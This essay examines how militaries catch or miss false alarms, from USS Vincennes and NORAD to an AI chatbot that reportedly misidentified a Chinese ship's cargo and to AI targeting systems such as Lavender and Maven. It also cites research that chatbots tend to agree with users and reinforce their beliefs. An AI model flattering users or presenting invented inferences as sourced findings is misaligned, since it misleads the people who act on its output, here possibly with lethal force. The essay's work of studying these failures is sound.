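The crew of Vincennes tried to check what the aircraft was. One sailor looked for the flight in airline timetables but missed it. The crew also sent radio warnings and received no answer. The silence seemed to support the idea that the aircraft was hostile, but an airline pilot might not have realised that the warnings were meant for him. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, later wrote that he hadn't considered the aircraft a threat. The captain of Vincennes needed a second view like this, but it didn't reach him in time.

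In December 2024 another American cruiser, USS Gettysburg, was directing air defence for the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The carrier's jets had just attacked Houthi targets in Yemen, and the Houthis had responded sooner than the crew expected. The strike group shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones around that time, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*. Gettysburg then fired at two F/A-18 jets returning to the carrier. One crew ejected just before a missile destroyed their jet, and the other missile narrowly missed the second jet.

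The Navy released its investigation a year later. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), blames poor cohesion across the strike group, too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup", the duty to speak up firmly when a colleague is making a mistake. Gettysburg had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the group. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), the ship's officers had taken no part in planning the strikes, and its watch team didn't understand when or how the jets would return.

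Two systems should have shown that the jets were friendly. Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) sends a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. Link 16 is a data network on which aircraft report their identities and positions. Both had been failing for weeks. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and the radar on an early-warning aircraft overhead had problems, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. A new watch had just come on duty, and The Washington Times (2025) reports that its members didn't know the IFF was faulty. They mistook the jets, which appeared as unknown contacts, for cruise missiles.

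According to Marine Corps Times, the investigators traced the error partly to an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. The belief mattered because a contact's silence is weaker evidence of a missile when the equipment is faulty. For example, if a contact has a 10% chance of being a missile before the ship questions it, missiles never answer, and friendly jets answer 98% of the time, silence raises the chance of a missile to about 85%. If a fault means friendly jets answer only half the time, silence raises it to about 18%. The screen looks the same in both cases, so a watch team that doesn't know about the fault can't tell which figure applies.

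The captain still had reasons to shoot quickly. A cruise missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 30 kilometres in 100 seconds. If a hit would kill 50 sailors on average and a mistaken shot would kill two aircrew, shooting saves lives on average whenever the contact is more than about 4% likely to be a missile, by the earlier formula for acting on uncertain claims. An 18% chance would therefore be enough to justify shooting if the ship had no other way to identify the contact.

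But the investigators found that people across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. They judged the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and found that the admiral in charge of the group should have stopped the second shot.

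The events on the carrier show how hard it can be to stop an engagement once it has begun. The strike group's lawyer was the first person there to notice a serious problem, when he or she saw friendly markings on a contact that the crew had labelled a missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain could have ordered Gettysburg to hold fire, but did not do so for almost five minutes. Gettysburg had fired both missiles within about a minute, so by then an order could have protected only a third jet, which the cruiser was tracking but never fired on.

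Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three similar cruisers, gave a more detailed account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* before the Navy released its findings. He writes that one operator on Gettysburg had received a friendly IFF reply from the jet, and that another had recognised its radar but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking. He also writes that someone on the carrier called the jet friendly over the radio, but not forcefully enough. Eyer relied on unnamed sources, so his details need caution. They fit the official finding about backup, and they suggest that adding another sensor would have helped less than making sure the captain heard from the people who already knew the jet was friendly.

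### The two-sensor rule for nuclear warning

A mistaken response to a nuclear alarm could kill millions of people, so the American warning system includes an independent check. Before treating an attack as real, officials look for agreement between two types of sensor that work on different physical principles. Specialists call this dual phenomenology. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust soon after launch. Ground radars bounce radio waves off the missile, but only after it has risen above their horizon, which can take several more minutes. Sunlight on clouds may fool a heat sensor, and the rising moon may return a radar echo, but neither is likely to fool both types of sensor.

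Comparing two types of sensor helps greatly if their errors are independent. If each type gave one false alarm a year, lasting ten minutes, the two would overlap only about once in 26,000 years. But computers combine the data and pass them on to commanders, and a fault at that stage can make a false attack appear on many screens at once. Staff then have to check directly what each sensor detected.

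On 9 November 1979, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, a technician mistakenly put a training tape into a computer at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command. The tape simulated a large Soviet attack, and the system sent the warning across the US nuclear command network. Staff contacted the radar sites, which had detected no attack. This procedure was the main check, but tensions with Moscow were also low and officers had doubted the warning from the start. NORAD's commander later said that nobody could reproduce the exact failure (UPI, 2019).

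The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* recounts that a faulty computer chip caused the next alarms, on 28 May, 3 June and 6 June 1980. The alarm on 3 June was the most serious. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* reports that bomber crews went to their stations and that Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser, heard by phone that 2,200 missiles were coming. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* places that call in November 1979 instead.

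Officers caught this error through procedure too. They suspended the alert because the warning sensors showed nothing unusual, according to Commonplace Facts (2015), a history blog. Operators also used their judgement, because their screens showed 2 incoming missiles, then 0, then 200, which made no sense as an attack, according to The Black Vault, which publishes declassified records. The White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) reports that when the fault recurred on 6 June, staff handled it without the high-level conference call of three days earlier, though some bomber crews still started their engines.

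The Soviet response to the false alarm of 26 September 1983 depended far more on one man. Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, was the duty officer at a secret command centre outside Moscow, according to an article archived by News Sniffer. Soviet satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches, and his screens showed five American missiles. Ground radars could not yet have detected real missiles, so the lack of radar detections was little evidence that the alarm was false. Petrov told his superiors that it was false because he thought the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he distrusted the new satellite system.

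Gizmodo credits him with deciding not to launch a counterattack because of a "funny feeling" in his gut. That overstates his authority, since his job was to report warnings and his superiors would have decided how to respond. But they would have had only minutes, and a duty officer's confident report of an attack would have made caution much harder. A less sceptical officer could have followed the same instructions and passed the alarm on as real.

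### What made it possible to stop

The cases differ in whether people had a separate source of data, whether they expected an attack and how long they could wait.

| Case | Separate source of data | Expectation of attack | Time to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | A nearby frigate, whose captain's view arrived too late | High, during a gunboat battle | A few minutes |
| Kabul, 2021 | No intelligence from the ground | High, after the airport bombing | Hours of watching, but with an attack feared at any moment |
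| Gettysburg, 2024 | Other people in the strike group who had the right information | High, after real missile attacks | Very little, but enough for a call |
| NORAD, 1979 | Radar sites | Low | Minutes |
| NORAD, 1980 | Satellites and radars | Uncertain, but the missile counts looked wrong | Minutes |
| Petrov, 1983 | Radars that could not yet help | High in general, but not for an attack with five missiles | Minutes |

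These cases are too few to show how much each condition matters, and they are a biased sample because a nuclear false alarm that nobody caught might have left no survivors to study it. But the separate data source seems to have helped most where staff had a routine for consulting it. NORAD's staff contacted the radar sites as part of their job, while Gettysburg's captain depended on other people to interrupt him.

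A low expectation of attack is a less reliable protection. It made officers rightly sceptical in 1979, but in 1973 it led Israeli analysts to dismiss signs of a real invasion. Repeated false alarms can also make people complacent. After the 1979 alarm, Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, complained that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that he was disturbed by the complacency about handling them. Petrov's reasoning was safer than a general belief that war was unlikely, because he compared the warning with what a real attack should look like. He would have found a report of 500 missiles harder to dismiss, because it would have looked much more like a real attack.

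Whether leaders can wait to check an alarm depends partly on what would happen if it were real. The United States had nuclear submarines that could survive a first strike, so its president didn't have to launch before the first warhead landed. The military could also take reversible steps. According to a memo described by Time, Defence Secretary Harold Brown told President Jimmy Carter in 1980 that the computers might sometimes be misleading, but that there was "no chance" of anyone taking irretrievable action on ambiguous computer information.

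That assurance was probably too strong, because even a reversible step can frighten the other side. If Soviet officers had seen American bombers preparing to take off, they might reasonably have begun their own preparations, and each side could then have treated the other's precautions as confirmation. Reversible steps are safer when the enemy can't mistake them for an attack. At an airport, for example, guards might close a gate and move people away from it while analysts re-examine an approaching car.

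## Intelligence reports written with AI

In the spring of 2026, American forces preparing to board a Chinese ship came close to acting on a false claim in an intelligence report, even though they had more time than a crew under missile attack. The report looked ordinary, but its analyst had used AI both to work out what the ship was carrying and to write up the answer. Lillis and Cohen first reported the episode for CNN on 18 September, citing four unnamed people familiar with it. Neither the Pentagon nor US Special Operations Command Pacific responded to CNN's request for comment.

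### The Chinese ship

In *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, Schuler (2026) writes that during the war with Iran, an analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

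Commanders began preparing to intercept the ship. Two of the sources told CNN that armed personnel were getting ready to board and military aircraft were already in the air. Officials then looked more closely at the intelligence, found the mistake and halted the operation. The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

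CNN's sources described the report as "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The second remark is an opinion. A mistaken boarding might have caused only a diplomatic row, but because China has nuclear weapons, it could also have done far more harm. If a mistaken boarding did three times as much harm as a correct one did good, commanders would have needed to be more than 75% sure of the cargo, by the earlier formula for acting on uncertain claims.

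CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The distinction between commercial and government chatbots may matter less than it seems, because a former senior official described the government's internal tools as "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* points out that it is also unknown what checks the report went through before its release, and whether the analyst realised that the chatbot had introduced an error.

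Many other outlets repeated the story, but this adds little evidence because they all rely on CNN's four sources. They disagree on some details. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* places the analyst at Special Operations Command, working with information from its Pacific command in Hawaii. Business Today's *Ghosts in the machine* places the analyst inside the Pacific command. Most accounts credit unnamed "officials" with catching the error, while The Indian Express credits more experienced analysts.

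Most accounts attribute the misidentification to the chatbot, but The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes it to the analyst. This difference could matter more, though it may only be loose wording. If the chatbot gave a cautious answer and the analyst overstated it, a more accurate chatbot would not have prevented the mistake.

Defenders of the current system can fairly say that a human check worked, since nobody boarded the ship, but it worked very late. The officials found the error by examining intelligence that the military already had, so someone could have done the same before the report went out, when the mistake would have led only to a deleted draft.

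### How a report loses its sources

The chatbot's exact answer is not public, but an invented example shows how the source of a claim can get lost. Suppose a ship is carrying vacuum pumps, which have many uses, from freeze-drying food to enriching uranium.

| Stage | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Manifest | 12 vacuum pumps |
| Public website | The buyer once supplied a nuclear research centre |
| Intercepted call | Someone asks when "the special order" will arrive |
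| Chatbot's answer | The pumps are probably for enriching uranium |
| Formatted report | The ship is carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme |

The first three rows could all be true and the last one false. The caller may have been asking about a wedding cake.

The first loss happens when the chatbot mixes the sources. A language model takes in the manifest, the website and the call as one long stretch of text, and generates its answer a few characters at a time. This process doesn't automatically record which source led to which phrase. Many chatbots can add citations, but the model may generate those too, so a citation can point to a real document that doesn't support the claim. The link between the pumps and uranium might come from the model's training and not from any of the three sources, in which case there is no document to cite.

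Next, the formatted report in the example turns the chatbot's guess into a statement by leaving out the word "probably". If the analyst pastes in only the chatbot's answer and asks for a report, the software has no manifest to check it against. It can make the sentence clearer and more official without adding any evidence for it. A human editor given only that answer would have the same problem, but might ask the analyst how she knew.

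The standard format makes an AI-written report look as if people have reviewed it. Ynetnews describes it as the kind of document that military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable. That habit made some sense when a report in the right format usually came from a trained person who had spent hours on it, but AI can produce the same format in seconds.

For example, suppose half of all drafts get a proper review, and all of those end up in the standard format. If only 5% of unreviewed drafts end up in that format, a reader can be about 95% sure that a report in it has been reviewed. If AI puts every unreviewed draft into the format as well, the figure falls to 50%. The reports look the same as before, so readers have no reason to become more careful.

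Secrecy can add to false confidence in a report. A report that draws on intercepted calls needs a high classification, even if its main claim comes from a public website. A commander who sees the classification may assume that the secret material supports the claim. The classification also limits who can read the report, so fewer people can notice when the secret material doesn't support the claim.

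People lost track of sources long before chatbots, as the NSA did in the Gulf of Tonkin case. But those intercepts passed through listening stations, translators and analysts, and some of those people interpreted them differently. One of CNN's sources, quoted in Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, said that "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster." With a chatbot, one analyst can combine the sources, interpret them and write the report without a colleague seeing any of the steps.

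### Sourcing rules that should have exposed the error

The intelligence agencies' rules on sourcing and reasoning, Directives 206 and 203, already cover most of this. It isn't clear that they applied to this analyst, who worked for a military command, but they are a good standard for what the report needed.

The primary source here was the manifest or the intelligence about it. A chatbot is no substitute, because it has no access to the cargo and can only draw on what others have written. With a proper citation, an officer planning the boarding could have asked to see the line about nuclear components and, if there was none, would have learned that the claim was an inference.

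In the pump example, the rules on assumptions and alternatives would require writing that the manifest lists 12 pumps, that the analyst suspects a nuclear use, and that the buyer might run a food factory. A commander might still have sent an aircraft to follow the ship, but he would have been much less likely to prepare to board it.

Agencies could get around these rules in two ways. An interception at sea might well qualify for the exception that lets agencies add their sources later. An analyst could also ask AI to write the citations and the list of alternatives, and the report would then appear to meet the standards even if nobody had opened any of the sources.

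A more practical rule would apply to the one or two claims the action depends on. Before forces move, someone other than the author would open the original source for each claim and confirm that it supports the wording. For the Chinese ship, this probably meant reading a cargo list, which would have taken far less time than launching aircraft. The officials who stopped the operation eventually did something very similar.

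### How often language models misread documents

CNN could not establish which chatbot was used in this case, so nobody outside the military can look up its error rate. The Maritime Executive notes that older and cheaper chatbots tend to invent more than the newest ones, which can still make mistakes. One model's error rate would therefore be a poor guide to another's. The rate would also depend on the documents, since a short, clear manifest is easier to summarise than hundreds of pages that contradict one another.

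A useful test would count several kinds of error separately. The model may make a claim that no document supports, attach a real citation to the wrong claim, or leave something out. For example, a ship's file might contain an early manifest listing vacuum pumps and a corrected one listing refrigerators. A summary that mentions only the pumps could cite the first manifest accurately. Someone who checked every sentence against its citation would find no error and would still think the ship carried vacuum pumps.

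Even a low error rate per statement can produce many faulty reports. The table assumes a report with 20 factual statements whose errors are independent.

| Chance that each statement is wrong | Chance that the report contains at least one error |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 18% |
| 5% | 64% |

Most such errors would be harmless, like a wrong date in a background paragraph. The serious ones would change what a commander does, and they are likely to be surprising. Nuclear components are so rare among ordinary cargoes that even if a chatbot seldom invents them, most of its reports of them could be false alarms, as with the earlier test for illicit cargo.

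Even a low error rate can produce many misleading answers when many people use AI. According to TechRadar, the Pentagon reported that more than 1.3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and had entered tens of millions of prompts within five months. If one in every thousand of 20 million prompts led to a seriously misleading answer, there would be 20,000 such answers. If users caught 95% of them, 1,000 would remain. Most would concern routine office work, but a single one about a Chinese ship could contribute to a mistaken use of force.

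### The rules for using AI

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced the Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy in January 2026 to make the military an "AI-first" force. He promised to "unleash experimentation" and "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". Schuler reports that the strategy includes AI-enabled decision support from campaign planning to "kill chain execution". It also includes an effort to turn intelligence into military capabilities faster. The department ordered in the accompanying memo that AI models go directly to its three million civilian and military personnel, at all classification levels.

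The Pentagon also has principles for responsible AI, which require its systems to be traceable, reliable and governable and make its personnel responsible for using appropriate judgement. These principles are sensible but too general to show how an analyst should use a chatbot's answer. For instance, a system that logs every question and answer could be traceable even if the report an analyst sends to a commander cites nothing.

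CNN found no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. Parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different tools and follow different orders and safety rules. The tools also come from many suppliers. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* lists a reported deal in February for the military to use Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company, and a partnership in May with Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon.

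There is a reasonable case for letting each organisation set its own rules. A team that translates radio calls has different problems from one that orders spare parts, and some of CNN's sources thought the decentralised approach created room for innovation. But an officer in the Middle East may act on an intelligence report written in Hawaii without knowing what the author's office requires. A common standard could therefore cover only the reports that an office sends to others, and leave each office free to choose its tools.

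Labelling would be an obvious part of such a standard. But a note saying only that the author used AI would help very little, because it could refer to anything from correcting the spelling to identifying the cargo. In the ship report, AI supplied the main finding as well as the format, and readers needed to know that the finding came from AI. If most reports soon carry the same note, readers will also stop noticing it. A more useful label would identify each important claim that came from a model and name the person who checked it against the original source.

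According to Hindustan Times, one of CNN's sources saw a similar gap in targeting and said there was "no real guidance" on how keeping a human in the loop would prevent civilian casualties or friendly fire.

### The case for using AI widely

American intelligence agencies collect far more raw material than their analysts can read. That is the best reason to use AI, because analysts' judgment is no help with a warning they never read. Officials also worry that China or another rival will one day use AI to act faster than they can, according to *Hé lộ sự cố Mỹ suýt tấn công tàu Trung Quốc*, a detailed account of CNN's story in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong.

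In the summer of 2026, CIA director John Ratcliffe said, "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach to emerging tech," and added that no such approach exists (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*).

The benefit could be large even if the software makes many errors. Suppose an agency has 100,000 documents, 10 of them important, and its analysts have time to read 1,000. If they choose at random, they will usually find none of the important ones. If software flags 8 of the 10, along with 2% of the rest, the analysts will have about 2,000 flagged documents, nearly all of them unimportant. If they read 1,000 of these, they will find about 4 of the important ones.

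The software helps in this example because people still read the originals, so a false alarm wastes only a few minutes of their time. In the ship case, the danger came from sending the chatbot's answer on as a finding. The analyst could have used the chatbot the way these people use the software, by treating its answer as a reason to look at the manifest again.

AI can still save time when a person checks each report. If a report takes four hours to draft and one hour to check, and AI cuts the drafting to ten minutes, the total falls from five hours to 70 minutes. But at that rate an analyst can draft 48 reports in an eight-hour day, while a reviewer can check only eight. Managers who judge the office by its output will then be tempted to shorten the checks or drop them.

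Longtime intelligence officials told CNN that AI already puts pressure on analysts to produce and share reports faster. They also said that younger analysts who are used to the tools tend to trust the answers without checking them. Older officials often say such things about younger colleagues, so the second claim is weak evidence by itself.

Defense One (2026) describes research with similar findings. Researchers at Wharton, a business school, reported in January that people who use language models spend less and less time checking the results, and go along with the model even when they know it is wrong. They call this "cognitive surrender". A Princeton paper in February found that chatbots' tendency to agree with users gives people false confidence and reinforces what they already believe. An analyst who suspects a ship and asks whether its cargo could be nuclear may therefore get a more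 alarming answer than one who asks what the cargo is.

Analysts also make mistakes without AI, as they did over Iraq's aluminium tubes. A fair test would give the same documents to analysts with and without a chatbot, and compare how many false claims each group left in its final report and how many real threats it missed. The ship incident can't show whether analysts make more mistakes with AI, because it was one error and nobody has published how many accurate reports the same methods produced.

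Ratcliffe is right that no method is free of risk, but the risk varies greatly with the use, and a bad summary of a budget meeting wastes only an afternoon. He also can't keep his promise to "course correct" unless he hears about mistakes, and the public learned of this one only because people spoke to CNN months later. Without a requirement to report such errors, other offices might not learn about them any sooner than the public did.

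### The senators' request for an investigation

Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for investigations within days of CNN's story. They wrote to Hegseth and to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. They wanted the inspectors general, the departments' internal watchdogs, to have unrestricted access to the records and to publish more of their findings. Their request covered the Chinese ship and the strike on the school in Minab. It also covered any similar cases the government has not disclosed, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report. However, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites sources who blame people for the school strike.

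The senators accused the administration of putting the rapid adoption of AI ahead of "effective governance". They criticised Hegseth's department for treating rules as obstacles, and the administration for revoking National Security Memorandum 25, a 2024 presidential directive on AI in national security. They accepted that AI has a place in intelligence analysis, but wrote that strong standards should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No agency could guarantee this, just as none can guarantee reports without human errors. A requirement to check the claims behind any use of force would be easier to meet and enforce.

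The three senators relied on public reports and wrote only of a "potential" hallucination, so their letter is not independent evidence for CNN's account of the incident. Gulf News also notes that the material they released did not independently establish the failures. All three belong to the minority party, so they have little power to force an answer. There is no public sign so far that an inspector general has taken up their request.

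An investigator with full access could answer most of the open questions about the ship fairly quickly. The release records should show whether a supervisor read the report before it went out. The chat log, if anyone kept it, would show which sources the chatbot had, how confident its answer was, and whether the analyst had already mentioned nuclear weapons in the question.

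## Targets proposed by AI

The analyst in the ship case asked a chatbot about one cargo. Targeting software instead searches records on thousands of buildings or people and lists possible targets, which can include people no analyst had suspected. A reviewer starts with a name and a score, and has to decide how hard to look for reasons to reject the target.

### Israel's Gospel and Lavender

The Israeli army used two AI systems to propose targets in the war in Gaza that began in October 2023. Gospel recommends buildings, and Lavender marks people. In November 2023, the army wrote on its website that Gospel automatically extracts recent intelligence and recommends a target to a researcher. The army's goal was for the recommendations to match the researcher's own identifications completely. This is a strange goal for a check, because complete agreement could mean that the software is perfect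 or that researchers approve whatever it recommends.

Speed was a large part of AI's appeal. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli army, said in 2023 that the army had once found about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the war of May 2021 a machine produced 100 a day.

Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from the journalist Yuval Abraham's *Lavender* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, partner news outlets in Israel. He interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said engineers trained the software on data about known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad to look for people with similar traits, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months. According to the officers, the software then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100.

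Such traits can become less useful when circumstances change. Moving house often may be a useful sign in peacetime if few ordinary people do it, but nearly everyone does it once bombing has driven most families from their homes.

Someone must choose a cut-off to turn a set of scores into a list of targets. The table shows how much this choice can matter in an invented territory with a million adults, 30,000 of them militants.

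| Cut-off | Militants marked | Other people marked | Share of marked people who are not militants |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 15,000 (50%) | 970 (0.1%) | 6% |
| Medium | 24,000 (80%) | 9,700 (1%) | 29% |
| Low | 28,500 (95%) | 48,500 (5%) | 63% |

The software is equally good in all three rows. A commander can get more targets by lowering the cut-off, but reviewers will then receive a longer list with a larger share of mistakes. Abraham's sources recalled superiors constantly demanding more targets.

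### Twenty seconds for each person

Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war, according to Abraham. The army let officers use the list widely after intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people and found that about 90% were linked to the armed groups. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 had no such link.

Testing a random sample is a sound method, but the result applies only to the cut-off the staff tested and depends on whom they counted as a militant. One source told Abraham that the training data included employees of Gaza's internal security ministry, whom the source did not consider militants. If the staff used the same loose definition when they checked the sample, they would have counted these mistakes as correct identifications.

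One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks. He and his colleagues did not have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the software had marked someone.

Checking only that a target is male can catch just one kind of mistake, a woman marked as a militant. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 marked people were marked by mistake, and that 30 of those 100 are women. A perfect check would remove the 30 women and leave 70 errors among 970 people, or about 7%. The reviewer would still approve a male police officer, a man with the same nickname as a militant, or a man who had bought a militant's old phone.

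The shorter reviews saved considerable time. Reviewing 37,000 people takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and 18,500 hours at 30 minutes each. Fifty analysts working eight hours a day would need more than six weeks for the longer reviews. An army could find fifty analysts, but it would have to carry out fewer strikes during those weeks.

The Israeli army denied much of this account. It said it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom forces may attack. It also said analysts must examine each target independently. Part of this dispute is about words, because a database that gives each person a score can work as a target list if officers treat it as one. But the claim about independent examination can't be reconciled with a 20-second check of someone's sex.

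Later evidence supports parts of Abraham's reporting. In April 2024 The Guardian reported on a talk from the previous year in which an Israeli intelligence colonel described using machine learning to find new militants from a list of known ones, though he added that people made the decisions. His description fits poorly with the army's denial. In December 2024 The New York Times reported that an order issued on the first day of the war had let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike, close to what Abraham's sources had told him. That month, The Washington Post reported that an internal audit had found that Arabic-language software misunderstood slang.

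None of these reports measured Lavender's error rate. In 2025 The Guardian and +972 reported that Israeli military intelligence had listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead, at a time when Gaza's health ministry had counted 53,000 deaths. The army disputed the figures. Even if they are right, an outsider can't tell from them how often the software marked the wrong person, because the gap includes people who died next to a correctly identified target and fighters whom nobody had named.

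### Maven in the Iran war

The United States relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System, which classifies targets and recommends weapons for them, in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) cites senior officials as saying that the Pentagon used Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation from September, reports that Maven draws on more than 150 data inputs. These include satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals, according to UNDEF's *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán ensombrece el impulso*, an article on the website of an Argentine defence university.

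To combine such data, software must work out which records describe the same place, which it can do by comparing coordinates. A new satellite image and an intercepted call may then appear on the screen beside an old database entry for the same compound, even if only the old entry describes the compound as a naval base.

According to Albergotti, users plan strikes in Maven by clicking, dragging and dropping, and the system can suggest targets and help rank them. He compares this to a food-delivery app that recommends meals. The comparison is flippant but useful, because people choosing from a menu mostly compare the items and seldom question whether the descriptions are accurate. Users choosing among suggested targets may do the same.

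Accounts differ on how much the language models inside Maven did. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti's sources told him that Claude scanned and summarised documents, and that language models were a long way from making targeting decisions. US forces struck close to 1,000 targets that day, so some accounts may have confused suggesting targets with striking them. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive doesn't know whether or how the military used the company's software to select targets in Iran.

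Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, said on 11 March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", as quoted in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. He also said that AI could cut work that took hours or days to seconds. If the target list grows as preparation gets faster, humans could still make every final decision but have much less time for each.

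### The hours that review would take

Nobody has published how long American reviewers spent on each target, but it is possible to calculate how much time a given standard of review would need. As an illustration, if US forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days, they averaged about 342 a day. They struck more than 1,000 on the first day.

| Review time per target | Total for 342 targets | Total for 1,000 targets |
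|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 171 hours | 500 hours |
| 2 minutes | 11 hours | 33 hours |

These figures measure the rate of strikes, not the time spent on review. Planners had prepared many of the targets before the war, some of them years earlier, so analysts could have spent days on a building that forces struck in a busy week. A moving launcher that a drone found on the morning of the strike would not have had that earlier preparation.

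A large military headquarters can find enough people to provide 171 hours of review in a day, which takes about 21 people working eight hours each. The work would be much harder if every target needed several specialists, or if only a few people were qualified to do it. One person reviewing all 342 targets in an eight-hour day would have 84 seconds for each.

A large number of strikes doesn't prove that the reviews were careless. At Minab, forces struck a building that had stood in the same place for years, and analysts had plenty of chances to examine it.

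### The school at Minab

According to NDTV, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the compound of the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz, on the morning of 28 February. US forces were attacking a base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps beside the school.

Estimates of the number killed range from about 150 to more than 180, including between 120 and 168 children. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 killed and 95 wounded. Iranian state media reported at least 168 children and 14 teachers killed, according to Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore in *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*.

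The building had once been part of the base. Satellite images show how it changed, according to Sofokleous10's *CNN* (2026), a Greek account of CNN's reporting, and a Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). NDTV adds details from commercial images.

| Date | What images showed or analysts recorded |
|---|---|
| 2013 | The building and the base are in one compound |
| 2015–2016 | A fence and a separate entrance appear |
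| 2017 | An outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth |
| 2018 | The walls are brightly painted, and there is a football pitch |
| 2019 | A US analyst records changes at the site in a separate intelligence tool |
| 2022 | New walls separate a neighbouring medical clinic |
| December 2025 | Dozens of people are in the yard, apparently playing |

Throughout this time, the main American target database listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The 2019 note never reached the database because the analyst's tool was not connected to it, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder. People reviewed the building several times after that, but nobody corrected the entry. If they all checked the target against the same database, the extra reviews added very little, because each would have repeated the same error.

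The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on people typing in updates. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) is supposed to replace it with an automated system called MARS, but that is years behind schedule, and congressional auditors pointed out long-standing problems in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never had a connection to MIDB. Outdated databases helped cause the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and in Syria in the mid-2010s some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

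Newer images might not have been enough to save the school. NDTV, citing The New York Times, reports that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. But its painted walls and football pitch were already there by early 2019, when such images would have been taken. The officials' images may have been older or less clear than the report suggests. They may also have shown a walled yard that nobody recognised as a playground, since a reviewer expecting a military compound can easily mistake a yard for a parade ground.

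Public sources identified the building more clearly. Albergotti writes that an internet search could have prevented the strike and that, according to Reuters, the school appeared in Iranian business listings. Visual investigators cited by ProPublica found that maps had marked the building as a school since at least 2013. These sources were useful because they were not copied from the American database.

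### A warning that commanders set aside

Military staff generally knew that much of their information was old. The platform they used to develop targets displayed alerts when data had not been checked for years, and a senior officer had to approve adding such a site to the strike list. Three people told CNN that commanders disregarded those alerts and approved some strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two of them said the reason was "expediency" in the rush to provide targets for the start of the war, KEYT reports.

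The alerts were a good check in principle, since they stopped the normal process and required a named person to decide. But an alert about old data shows only that nobody has looked at a target recently, not what is wrong with it. If hundreds of targets carry the same alert, the officer who approves them has no way to pick out the school.

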